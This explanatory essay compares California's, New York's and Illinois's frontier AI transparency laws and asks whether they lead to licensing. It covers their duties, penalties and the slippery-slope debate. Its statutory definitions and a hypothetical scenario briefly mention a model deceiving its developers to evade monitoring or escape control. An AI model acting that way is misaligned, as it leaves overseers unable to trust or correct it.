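# Do frontier AI transparency laws lead to licensing?

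## What do frontier AI transparency laws require, and how is a license different?

Frontier AI transparency laws require the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to a government body. California, New York and Illinois have each passed one since September 2025. Accelerationists, who think faster AI development is good and governments should mostly leave it alone, object that these duties are a first step toward licensing, under which nobody could build or release a powerful model without official permission. Many safety advocates, who campaign for rules against catastrophic risks from advanced AI, complain instead that disclosure does too little. For example, the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* introduced California's law as the "weaker sequel" to a bill the governor had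 vetoed the year before.

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) that December, but only after agreeing on changes with the legislature, because she thought the bill imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" (her memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). She signed the amended version on 27 March 2026. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, takes effect the same day, though its heaviest duties don't apply until 2028, so only the California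 law is in effect in December 2026.

SB 53 is based on the idea that companies know more about their models than officials do. GovAI's *Trust but Verify* (2026), first published by the Carnegie Endowment, describes an arrangement in which developers design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and government bodies check their claims. Licensing works differently, and several other policy instruments fall between the two.

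### The ladder from publication to license

The table ranks seven instruments by how much of the decision to release a model each one shifts from the developer to the state. The ranking does not reflect the work of complying, and a demanding reporting duty can easily take more staff time than a light registration requirement.

| Instrument | Who must act | If officials do nothing | Who must prove what |
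|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | The developer posts documents | The release goes ahead | The state, that a document is missing or false |
| Reporting duty | The developer tells an agency | The release goes ahead | The state, that a report is missing or late |
| Registration | The developer files its details, often with a fee | The release goes ahead once the developer has filed | The state, that the developer did not file |
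| Audit requirement | The developer hires an outside checker | The release goes ahead, even after a bad audit, unless another rule attaches a consequence | The developer must satisfy the auditor; the state must prove a violation in court |
| Binding safety standard or duty of care | The developer meets a standard that lawmakers or courts set | The release goes ahead, and any reckoning comes later | The state or an injured person, that the developer fell short |
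| Power to block a release | An official objects or orders a halt | The release goes ahead, after any waiting period | Usually the official, that there are grounds to stop it |
| License | The developer applies and an official approves | The release stays illegal | The developer, that it or its model meets the test |

The third column differs only in the last row. Every other instrument lets the developer release a model unless the agency stops it, so the release can go ahead even if the agency never reads its filings. A license forbids release until the agency approves it, which shifts the burden of delay to the developer. An understaffed agency has little effect on a company under a disclosure law, but under a licensing law it could hold up every release in its jurisdiction.

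A license also shifts the burden of proof, so that the developer has to show that a model is safe enough instead of the state having to show that it is dangerous. This matters a great deal because tests of a frontier model can reveal dangers but cannot show that no others exist.

A licensing rule forbids an activity until a government body permits it. Writers on AI policy also call this preapproval or preclearance. A license can apply to the company or to each model, and it can cover training, release or both. Under de facto licensing, developers wait for official consent even though no statute requires a license.

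No state has enacted a binding standard for frontier models, but New York came close. The RAISE bill that reached the governor's desk would have prohibited developers from deploying a model that posed an "unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The Forum classifies that clause as strict liability, though a test of unreasonable risk looks more like ordinary negligence. Under either reading, the clause was not a license, because the developer would have judged its own model and released it, and the state could have sued if the judgment was bad. The 2026 amendments repealed the whole article and replaced it with one that omits the clause.

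A statute could give an agency the power to block releases without creating a license. Suppose developers had to give the agency thirty days' notice of each release, and the agency could block it by objecting within that time. If the agency did not object, the release would be lawful on day thirty-one without the agency's approval. But if the agency could restart the thirty days by asking for more documents, its power would differ little from a license.

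### Who the three laws cover

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three statutes as one regulatory template. The definitions support this description, since they are nearly word for word the same in California's SB 53 (reproduced as enacted in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), the amending bill that contains the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

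Those texts are a more reliable source for figures than summaries, which often mix in numbers from drafts. For example, the United States Studies Centre's *Landmark laws for AI transparency* puts California's top fine at $10 million for repeated violations. The enacted maximum is $1 million. Lawmakers cut it from $10 million by amendment, according to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

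All three states define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including those used for later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A frontier developer is anyone who has trained such a model or started to. The heavier duties fall on large frontier developers, those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A start-up with a frontier model and little revenue must therefore publish a short model report and report incidents to the state, but it does not need a safety framework. It also does not face the main fines, because the principal penalty clause in each act names only large frontier developers.

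Most of the duties depend on the statutes' definition of "catastrophic risk", which has two parts that must both be met. First, a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do more than $1 billion of property damage. Second, the model must contribute to the incident by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime with no meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user. The Future of Privacy Forum's explainer lists these criteria as if any one were enough, which makes the term seem much broader than it is.

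### What developers must publish

A large frontier developer's central duty is to write, publish and follow a safety framework (called a "frontier AI framework" in the statutes), which describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten topics, including the capability thresholds at which the developer would treat a model as dangerous, the safeguards it would then apply, and its use of outside evaluators. The topics also include how the developer protects unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and the risks of using its own models in-house. The developer must review the framework every year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version with a justification within thirty days.

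The California and New York framework duties cover the same topics, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* calls them identical. But New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic, while California requires it to describe how it "approaches" each one. A strict regulator could use the words "in detail" to demand fuller descriptions.

None of the three acts sets a minimum standard for the framework. The developer chooses its own thresholds and safeguards, and it can loosen them later if it publishes the change and a reason. But it must follow the framework it publishes, and breaching it is a violation that carries a fine.

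The other public document is a transparency report on each new or substantially modified frontier model. Every frontier developer must give the model's release date, the languages and output types it supports, its intended uses and any restrictions on them. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results and the role of outside evaluators. Developers can meet these requirements with a system card, the long technical document that the big developers already issue with new models. The report is due "before, or concurrently with" release, so a developer can publish it at the same time as it opens the model to customers. No official has a right to see the report earlier.

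Developers may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must describe what kind of material they removed and keep the full version for five years. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for statements made in good faith that were reasonable at the time.

### What developers must report to the state

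Developers also have to tell the government things that the public does not hear. The main one is the critical safety incident, which comes in four kinds:

- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come about
- loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury
- theft of or tampering with model weights that causes death or bodily injury
- a model's deception of its own developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke it, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk

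Only the deception category covers events that have not yet hurt anyone or destroyed anything. If a foreign intelligence service copied a model's weights and nobody was injured, the theft alone would not meet the definition. California deliberately narrowed its definition in this way. According to the Assembly committee's analysis, amendments limited some categories to incidents that result in harm.

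California gives developers 15 days from discovering an incident to report it. New York and Illinois give them 72 hours from when they know enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. In all three states, a developer that discovers an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury has 24 hours to alert a suitable authority, such as the police.

Large frontier developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, normally every three months. In California the developer may choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the state in writing, but in New York and Illinois the agency has to agree to it. These summaries can give officials information about an unreleased model. Incident reports can too, because developers must report incidents that arise from their internal use of a model.

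Incident reports and internal-use summaries are exempt from public-records requests. The public gets a yearly digest of incidents with the names removed, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois.

California and Illinois also forbid retaliation against employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation, and they require large developers to run an anonymous internal reporting line and give anyone who uses it monthly updates. The protection covers only employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, although general whistleblower law still applies to everyone else. New York's amended article has no such section. SB 53 shifts the burden of proof to the developer in retaliation cases, but not on questions of model safety. If an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to their dismissal, for example,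 the developer must show by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway.

### Audits, penalties and each law's place on the ladder

Only Illinois requires an outside audit. A company must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies as a large frontier developer, whichever is later. Neither the company nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor gets access to unredacted documents, reports on whether the company has substantially complied, and describes any material deviation. Within 30 days, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

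Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* calls these "safety audits of frontier AI models", which slightly overstates their scope. The auditor checks whether the developer complied with the act's transparency section, including the duty to follow its own framework. The required report doesn't have to assess whether the framework was adequate or the model safe. A July 2025 draft of California's SB 53 included similar annual audits starting in 2030, but the enacted law has none. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the 2030 date was meant to give an industry of AI auditors time to grow.

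| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety framework due | In force now | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |
| Reports go to | Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; incidents also to the attorney general |
| Incident deadline | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
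| Filing needed to operate | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| Outside audit | No | No | Yearly, from 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Highest instrument on the ladder | Reporting duty | Registration | Audit requirement |

In each state, only the attorney general can sue for the main penalties, and the attorney general must prove the violation. None of the acts lets an official delay, refuse or withdraw a model, and none sets a government safety standard. *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* (Moses, 2026) confirms that, as of mid-November 2026, no California rule set a substantive standard that a frontier model must meet before release. That may change, as the Governor of California announced "next steps on mandatory safety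 standards and oversight" on 18 November 2026 in *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026).

### Does New York's filing amount to a license?

Section 1428 of the amended RAISE Act is worded quite differently from the rest. Under it, "no large frontier developer may develop, deploy, or operate a frontier model" in New York unless it has a current disclosure statement on file and has paid its share of the regulator's costs. Like a license requirement, this bans an activity unless conditions are met. Illinois copied the provision almost word for word, and its version applies from the day the Illinois act takes effect, a year before the framework duty.

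The statement gives the developer's names and addresses, its significant owners and three contact people. A company that operates without one faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, after notice and a hearing, on top of what it owes in costs. That comes to about $365,000 a year, less than 0.1% of the revenue of even the smallest company covered. The attorney general might also argue that an unfiled statement is a document the developer failed to transmit, which would make the million-dollar penalty apply, but the article is unclear on this.

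So section 1428 does make filing a condition of operating, and a critic can fairly point to it. But the developer can lift the ban itself by filing and paying. The New York State Senate text has no provision that lets the office reject a complete statement, judge a model's merits or remove a company from the published list. That makes the filing a registration. It would become a license if officials could refuse or cancel the entry.

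It is unclear how much the office can demand. The statement must contain "all the information required by the office", and section 1429 lets the office write rules and consider further reporting or publication duties. The office could perhaps treat a thin statement as if none had been filed and start the daily penalty. But as the law is now written, it could demand a great deal from a developer and still have no power to refuse it permission.

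### One model under two laws

An imaginary company with $2 billion in revenue finishes training a model on 1 March 2027 and wants to release it on 1 May. The training used 4 × 10^26 operations.

Under SB 53, the company started training without asking anyone for permission, and its framework is already on its website. In March, its staff run the tests the company promised in the framework, which cover weapons knowledge, hacking and evasion of control. One of the hacking tests gives an ambiguous result, and the company's own managers decide that their safeguards are good enough. In April, its engineers begin using the model in-house, and the company sends a summary of the assessed risk to the Office of Emergency Services with its next quarterly submission. On 1 May, the company releases the model to customers and publishes the transparency report, including the ambiguous result, the same morning.

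If the report had left that result out, the attorney general could sue. The state would have to prove the omission, the company would risk up to $1 million for the violation, and the model would stay on sale while the case ran. (Had the company also operated in New York, it would have had one more errand before any of this, the disclosure statement and the payment.)

Now suppose California instead had a licensing law that forbids release until an agency finds that the developer has shown catastrophic risk to be acceptably low. The company trains the same model and runs the same tests. If the license also covered training, the company would have needed permission before the first training run. In April it applies and hands over its results. The agency asks about the ambiguous hacking test, and because the company has the burden of proof, the ambiguity counts against it. The company runs more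 tests. On 1 May the agency still has not decided, so the company cannot legally release the model, even if it is harmless. If the agency refuses, the company can change the model and apply again, or challenge the refusal in court.

Suppose the agency approves the model on 1 August, three months late, and on 20 August the company discovers that the model has been deceiving its developers to get around their monitoring. The deception is serious enough to count as a critical safety incident. The agency could suspend the license, and the model would come off the market while the company and the agency argued. Under SB 53, the company would have until 4 September to file a report. The Office of Emergency Services would have to review the report but could not order the company to withdraw the model.

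## Who says that transparency laws lead to licensing, and what do they claim?

Accelerationists fear that a state that starts by requiring AI companies to file reports will end by requiring them to get licenses. Many people have opposed licensing or SB 53, but few published objections connect the two. Most critics of SB 53 complained about its costs or its drafting. Those who wrote about licensing were mostly responding to proposals from 2023 or to the 2026 federal controls on model releases.

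### What the critics of SB 53 said

The plainest statement of the objection is a paraphrase by Semafor's technology editor, Reed Albergotti (2025), who wrote in *How California’s AI safety proposal could pose more risks* that AI companies opposed SB 53 "as the first step down an onerous slippery slope". He did not name any company that had said so, or say what the bill would lead to. He also noted that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, supported the bill.

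The only company he named was OpenAI, which he said had warned lawmakers that they could be creating the "CEQA of AI innovation". CEQA is the California Environmental Quality Act of 1970. Albergotti described it as a requirement that seemed simple but ended up tying the state down in long legal battles, so the comparison is a kind of slippery-slope argument, but about delay and lawsuits rather than licensing.

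OpenAI's wording was milder. Chris Lehane, its chief global affairs officer, made the comparison in a letter to Governor Newsom, *Recognition of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance* (2025). He wrote that nobody wanted to "inadvertently create" a CEQA for AI that would cost California its lead. In the same paragraph, he asked the state to exempt start-ups, and to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed the European Union's code of practice for AI models or a safety agreement with a federal agency. He did not mention SB 53 or licensing. He also said that the European code already had requirements similar to many that California was considering, and that OpenAI intended to sign it, so he was probably not objecting to disclosure itself.

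OpenAI got part of what it asked for. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, SB 53 lets the Office of Emergency Services designate federal rules as a substitute for the state's if they are at least as strict. By August 2026, OpenAI was asking California to add rules to SB 53, Fortune (2026) reported.

*California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* (Transformer, 2025) gave a different account of the lobbying, in which companies complained about needless paperwork, exposed trade secrets and a patchwork of state laws, mostly in the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener. Both accounts may be true, since lobbyists don't make the same argument in every meeting, but the slippery-slope account rests on one sentence about unnamed companies.

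Among named critics, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, came closest to linking state AI laws with licensing. Eleven days before Newsom signed SB 53, Thierer (2025) testified at the House hearing *AI at a Crossroads* that America would never have led the world in digital technology if it had let a "California Computer Commission" "license every aspect of interstate computing". This was a hypothetical about the history of the internet, and he aimed it at state regulation in general. He also said that Congress could consider light-touch AI rules of its own, including "new transparency requirements", so he evidently thought that a federal disclosure rule could stay light.

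He had criticized licensing directly two years earlier. TIME's *The Debate Is Heating Up Over Who Controls Access to AI* reported that he warned it would take "Orwellian" surveillance to stop developers from training frontier models without a permit, and that he doubted China would follow the same rules. These arguments against licensing don't address whether a reporting duty leads to it.

### Four claims inside one objection

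A slippery-slope argument objects to a first step on the ground that it makes a later, worse step more likely. Applied to transparency laws, it can mean any of four things:

- supporters intend licensing, and transparency is their first installment
- the laws build the means for licensing
- coverage will spread from a few giant companies to smaller ones
- voluntary or light duties will harden into heavy ones

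These need different evidence, and a critic can be right about one and wrong about the rest.

David Sacks, an investor and White House adviser, has come close to making the claim about intention. In June 2026 he warned against an "FDA for AI", modeled on the agency that approves drugs before sale, and said "there are some people who want to go that far" (Fox Business, *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China*, 2026). He was talking about federal policy, and the people he meant may or may not have worked to pass the state laws.

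The claim that transparency laws give governments the means to license is hard to find in the critics' own writing, but anyone can construct it from the statutes. A licensing agency would need a legal definition of the models it covers, staff who understand them, a list of the companies and a supply of test results. The state laws provide some of each. *Radical Optionality*, an essay urging governments to prepare for AI that could transform society within years or decades, recommends reporting duties partly as a way for governments to "develop expertise in securely collecting, analyzing, and sharing information" without putting significant barriers in the way of innovation. Officials with that expertise could run a licensing system better, but they could also write a narrower rule or conclude that they don't need one.

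Neil Chilson, a technology policy analyst, predicted in *More on SB 53* (2025), as the bill neared its final votes, that its coverage would expand. He found it illogical that SB 53 exempts smaller companies from its heaviest duties, because a model is no safer when a smaller company trains it. He advised firms that rely on the exemption to expect it to "narrow or vanish" once legislators had the votes. He also predicted that if large companies start customizing other developers' frontier models, which SB 53 doesn't regulate as he read the bill, California will try to regulate them too.

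Chilson had some evidence. The legislature wrote in the bill's findings that smaller companies' models may one day pose catastrophic risks and that "additional legislation may be needed at that time". The law also requires the California Department of Technology to recommend to the legislature every year, starting in 2027, whether to change the definitions that determine who is covered.

The bill's coverage shrank in the legislature, though. Amendments raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition by regulation. Some of the pressure to widen coverage came from industry groups. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, wrote jointly that the law should depend on a model's risk instead of its developer's size. They cited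 the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that small firms can build powerful models.

Even if Chilson is right, more companies would publish and report, but none would have to ask for permission. He didn't claim that any would, and he called SB 53 "less onerous and problematic" than SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed in 2024. Wider coverage would make a later license more burdensome, but it could also make one less likely by giving more companies a reason to fight it.

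The CEQA comparison rests on the claim about hardening. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) made a more literal version of that claim, arguing that a federal testing program, which President Trump's executive order had described as voluntary, was really a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". This is the clearest case of a critic explicitly calling a policy licensing, but the policy was a presidential order on testing, not a state disclosure law.

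### Objections that don't depend on a slope

Much of the opposition to transparency laws doesn't depend on the claim that they lead to licensing. In a joint letter, for example, the California Chamber of Commerce and two allied groups called a $1 million fine for a possible paperwork error excessive, and they wanted at least 60 days to correct a violation before facing a penalty. They also worried that hackers or foreign governments would get hold of the confidential risk summaries that developers send to the state. The closest they came to a slippery-slope argument was saying that special whistleblower rules for one industry set "a poor precedent".

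Other trade groups made similar objections. According to Albergotti, an analyst for the Chamber of Progress wrote that SB 53 "penalizes the absence of paperwork, not tangible harm". The Consumer Technology Association (CTA, 2025) objected to several California AI bills at once and told Newsom that signing any one of them would probably lower California's place in the association's ranking of innovation-friendly states.

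In April 2025, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) published a fuller case against disclosure mandates, Matt Perault's *AI Model Facts*. Perault argued that compliance is hardest for start-ups, because a large company can hand a disclosure to its legal department, while a start-up may not have a lawyer. He concluded that mandates could leave the market more concentrated.

Perault also thought that many mandates would violate the First Amendment, which limits the government's power to compel speech. He relied on two rulings by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* the court blocked a requirement that companies assess the risk of their services exposing children to harmful material. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* it blocked a law that made social media companies report on their content moderation policies. Perault reasoned that the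 Constitution mostly allows the state to compel only uncontroversial facts, and that a developer forced to speculate about future safety risks would, like the companies in those cases, have to express an opinion. He said the court applied the First Amendment even to disclosures that only the government sees, so the argument could apply to confidential reports as well as public ones. In *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws*, Sokhansanj and Arnold (2026) treat California as an early test case.

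If the courts accept this argument, they could strike down parts of a transparency law whether or not it leads to licensing. But Perault also proposed a compulsory fact sheet for each new base model, with its release date, supported languages, training-data cutoff and results on standard benchmarks. SB 53's transparency reports must also include the first two items. In *A roadmap for federal AI legislation*, a16z later listed a national standard for model transparency among its nine goals. The firm would be unlikely to propose disclosure mandates if it expected them to lead to licensing.

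The patchwork objection is also about laws spreading, but from state to state. The R Street Institute warned in *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry* (2025) that California's rules often become the national standard and that its lawmakers enjoy setting trends. New York and Illinois later followed California. This copying multiplies the paperwork, but it doesn't move any state closer to requiring permission.

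Not all free-market commentators opposed SB 53. The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* praised it for leaving room for experiment while giving the state timely information. Dean Ball, a former White House AI adviser and a prominent critic of SB 1047, doubted that SB 53 would do much for public trust in AI companies, but told Transformer that this "doesn't mean the bill isn't worth doing".

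### The licensing proposals of 2023

The suspicion that some people want licensing is well founded, because some called for it publicly in 2023. That May, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman told a Senate subcommittee that he would create an agency to license the most capable AI systems. The following February, Brookings' *Licensing AI is not the answer—but it contains the answers* (2024) still mainly criticized his proposal.

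Two months after the hearing, 24 authors from AI companies, universities and think tanks published a detailed scheme. Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), in *Frontier AI Regulation*, described three building blocks: a process for setting safety standards, ways to give regulators "visibility" into what developers are doing, and mechanisms to make developers comply. Reporting duties belong to the block on visibility and licensing to the block on compliance. (Not every listed author endorsed every claim.)

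The state laws have since enacted a good deal of this scheme:

| Building block in the 2023 paper | Tools it lists | Counterpart in the state laws |
|---|---|---|
| Safety standards | Expert-led standards that could later become legal requirements | None; each developer writes its own framework |
| Visibility for regulators | Disclosure, incident reports, registration, audits, whistleblower protection | Disclosure and incident reports in all three states; the other tools in one or two |
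| Compliance | Voluntary certification, fines by a supervisory authority, licenses | Fines that the attorney general seeks in court; no licenses |

A critic can therefore accurately say that California, New York and Illinois have adopted most of one block from a plan that included a license in another. But Anderljung and colleagues did not present licensing as the automatic next stage. They wrote that governments could consider increasing visibility right away, whereas a license was "only warranted for the highest-risk AI activities", where there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and other approaches looked inadequate. They thought that licensing the systems of 2023 might burden developers more than the risk justified. They also warned that hasty rules could lock in bad requirements, and that regulators without enough expertise could fall under the influence of the companies they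 regulate.

If those conditions were met, the license they had in mind could be required for any wide deployment of a frontier model, and a developer would keep it only by showing that it complied with a set of safety standards. They thought a second license, for development, might also be needed, because thieves can steal a model before its release and companies use their models in-house first. That license could require developers to store the model's weights securely and assess the risks before each new training run.

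Opponents in 2023 had an actual licensing proposal to argue against, so they didn't need a slippery-slope argument. According to Axios' *Battle brewing over AI licensing* (2023), IBM told the White House that licensing would be "an enormous obstacle", and both IBM and Google preferred to rely on existing agencies. Americans for Prosperity's *Why Congress shouldn't require licenses to build AI products* objected that officials could use licensing power to influence what AI systems tell people. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023) argued that the scheme in *Frontier AI Regulation* would give a few people full access to powerful models and everyone else only restricted services, and called such a gap in power unsustainable.

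### Do supporters of transparency laws want licensing?

Some people who favor regulation have explicitly described a path from notification to permission. Haydn Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, laid out such a path in phases. Companies would begin by notifying the government of large training runs. As models became more capable and riskier, regulators could require a risk assessment before each run, and "in time, this could even take the form of preapproval". For safety tests, companies would first share their own results, then outside bodies would run tests as well, and eventually regulators could decide whether to authorize a release.

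Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, proposed a mechanism in which the structures already in place would "generate their own internal incentives and pressures for closing loopholes". Accelerationists could cite that sentence to support their own argument. But Belfield was writing a year before SB 53 became law, and he called his path "stylized". Part of its first step was President Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, before the paper was posted online that July.

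Others describe transparency laws as a first step without specifying what should come next. *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), from Americans for Responsible Innovation, calls SB 53 "a good first step for transparency". Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* describes the state's approach as starting with transparency to build the evidence for future regulation. In the online forum thread *What are the theories of change behind SB53 and the RAISE act?*, someone asked whether the two bills were symbolic, useful in themselves or groundwork for something else. One reply pointed out that such bills establish large training runs as a thing to regulate and catastrophic risk as the problem to solve. The writer thought that good outside auditing, if it developed later, would enable "more concrete regulation with more teeth", but was not sure what the bills' authors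 had intended. Such regulation could mean binding standards or mandatory audits as easily as licenses.

The bill's official supporters gave more modest reasons. The *SB 53 Coalition Letter* (2025) from the advocacy group Encode, one of the bill's sponsors, presented the bill as carrying out the "trust but verify" recommendations of an expert group that Newsom had convened. The coalition was also too mixed to have a single plan. The Assembly committee's list of supporters includes AI safety organizations such as Redwood Research, but also the University of California, Mothers Against Media Addiction and a council of iron workers.

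In California, the stronger bill came first, which doesn't fit a plan to start small either. Senator Wiener proposed SB 1047, which would have regulated how companies develop models and made them liable for catastrophic harm. After Governor Newsom vetoed that bill, Wiener turned to a transparency bill. This suggests that he wanted more than transparency, but even SB 1047 was not a licensing law.

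Anthropic's endorsement is the best evidence that some supporters saw disclosure as an alternative to heavier regulation. In *Anthropic is endorsing SB 53* (2025), the company praised the bill for relying on disclosure "rather than the prescriptive technical mandates that plagued last year's efforts". It said the requirements would formalize what it and other leading developers already did. But it also called the bill a foundation to build on. It wanted developers to give more detail about their tests and regulators to be able to update the rules as the technology changed.

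Nine months later, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026) that the company had supported transparency laws in 2025 but that the risks "are clearly here" now. He concluded that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation", modeled on agencies like the Federal Aviation Administration. His analogy suggests licensing, since an airliner can't carry passengers until the aviation agency has certified it.

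Anthropic's detailed proposal accompanying the essay, *Advanced AI Framework* (2026), is less strict than the analogy. It offers lawmakers a range of options for letting an agency fine a developer or stop it from deploying further models. The agency would first have to identify a specific violation, such as a missing evaluation or a finding of significant catastrophic risk. Under one option, it would have to go to court for any remedy. On the ladder from publication to license, this is a power to block. The next month, Sacks nonetheless complained in a post about a push for agencies to "pre-approve" releases. Axios' *Kimi K3's performance bolsters Sacks' case against AI regulation* (2026) described the post as a possible response to Anthropic.

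OpenAI's proposal, published eight days before Anthropic's, did not go as far. Its outside evaluator could not block a release, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026).

### How much intentions prove

The claim about intention is therefore true of some people. Some supporters of frontier regulation have wanted licensing since 2023, and at least one important backer of SB 53 now wants the government to be able to block releases. Opponents can reasonably expect these people to lobby for stronger laws. But support for licensing has not been enough to produce it. Altman had asked for an agency, and Anderljung and colleagues cited polls in which 52% and 70% of Americans supported preapproval of some AI systems, yet the three state laws that followed do not require a license.

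Intentions also change. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed licensing in 2023, its head of global affairs warned about over-regulation in 2025, and the company asked California for more rules in 2026. Altman's testimony would have been a poor guide to the company's position on SB 53. Anthropic's change of position is equally a reason to be cautious about relying on supporters' moderate statements, because a company can sincerely prefer disclosure one year and ask for stronger powers the next. The legislators who write the next law will not be bound by either company's statements.

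Some versions of the objection don't require anyone to intend licensing. Lehane used the word "inadvertently" and feared a law that does unintended damage, so proof that every supporter of SB 53 opposed licensing would not address his objection.

It is harder to show that a transparency law makes licensing more likely than it would otherwise be, as the slippery-slope argument requires. A law could do this, for example, by giving advocates of licensing evidence or a ready-made agency. But if people favor both reporting and licensing because they think AI is dangerous, they would campaign for licensing even without a transparency law. Amodei attributed his change of view to the growth of the risks, not to anything companies had disclosed under SB 53. Disclosures could also weaken the case for licensing. Anderljung and colleagues would license only if there were signs of large-scale danger that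 lighter rules could not handle, and several years of incident reports with nothing serious in them would make that harder to argue.

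## By what steps could a reporting duty turn into a license?

Rizzo and Whitman write in *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* (2003) that a slippery-slope argument needs a first step, a worse later step, and a process by which taking the first makes the second more likely. Critics of SB 53 said a good deal about the first step, and some feared licensing, but almost none described a process linking the two.

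The law professor Eugene Volokh, in *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope* (2003), uses "slippery slope" for any case in which a decision you may like ends up "materially increasing the probability" that other people will make one you oppose. By that definition, a reporting duty could start a slippery slope to licensing even if licensing remained far from certain and the two policies didn't resemble each other.

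### When is the argument sound?

In *Slippery Slopes* (1985), which Volokh treats as the leading earlier work, Frederick Schauer argued that a slope needs either imprecise language or limited understanding, because the person who applies a rule later is often not the person who wrote it. By that test, New York's demand for "all the information required by the office" is more slippery than a threshold of 10^26 operations, because it leaves officials far more to interpret. Volokh thinks slopes can form even where the line is perfectly clear, because other voters, judges and legislators who could draw a line between reporting and licensing may choose not to.

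This also answers the most common reply to the argument, which is that California can require reports now and still refuse to require licenses later. Rizzo and Whitman call this the automaton objection, because people who raise it accuse the critic of treating future lawmakers as machines that can't stop themselves. But the lawmakers who would have to refuse licensing will be different people, or the same people in a different situation. A senator who voted for SB 53 and opposes licensing may have left office by the next bill, and if she hasn't, she will have only one vote.

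Volokh concedes that slippery slopes would be rare if voters were fully rational, had unlimited time for politics and always preferred a compromise to the extreme they liked least. A license that is unpopular now would then stay unpopular whether or not the state collected reports. Each of his mechanisms depends on some way that real voters and legislators differ from this description.

Waiting to see what happens may not settle whether reporting duties lead to licensing because, as Rizzo and Whitman point out, a convincing warning can prevent the slide it predicts. If no state ever licenses frontier models, the critics of SB 53 may have been wrong, or people may have listened to them.

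### What makes people believe it?

*The Slippery Slope Argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2006) tested what makes slippery-slope arguments convincing. Sixty psychology students at Cardiff University each rated four short arguments, on topics such as identity cards and euthanasia, from 0 to 10. The arguments varied in how probable the bad outcome seemed and how bad it was. In one version, doctors warned that clear guidelines for voluntary euthanasia would be hard to write, and the feared outcome was "medical murder". The students rated arguments as stronger when the outcome was more probable, and also when it was worse.

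Another of their experiments, again with 60 students, tested a possible reason why slippery slopes occur. In an invented dispute in Finland, land qualified for protection if it had an unusually high number of large animal species. Some students learned that a site with 194 species had qualified, and others that a site with 218 had. Asked whether a site with 179 species should qualify too, 11 of 15 students in the first group said yes, compared with none of 15 in the second. Other students instead rated an argument that protecting the first site would lead to protecting the one with 179. Their average rating was 4 when the first site had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. Accepting a borderline case seems to stretch the category, and people seem to judge a slippery slope argument partly by how far the category would have to stretch.

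*The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) supported both findings with a fuller set of experiments. Probability again had a robust effect, and people found arguments stronger when they put similar items in the same category. In the last, correlational experiment, participants' confidence in their own sorting predicted how strong they found the argument, and this relationship varied with how similar the two ends of the slope were.

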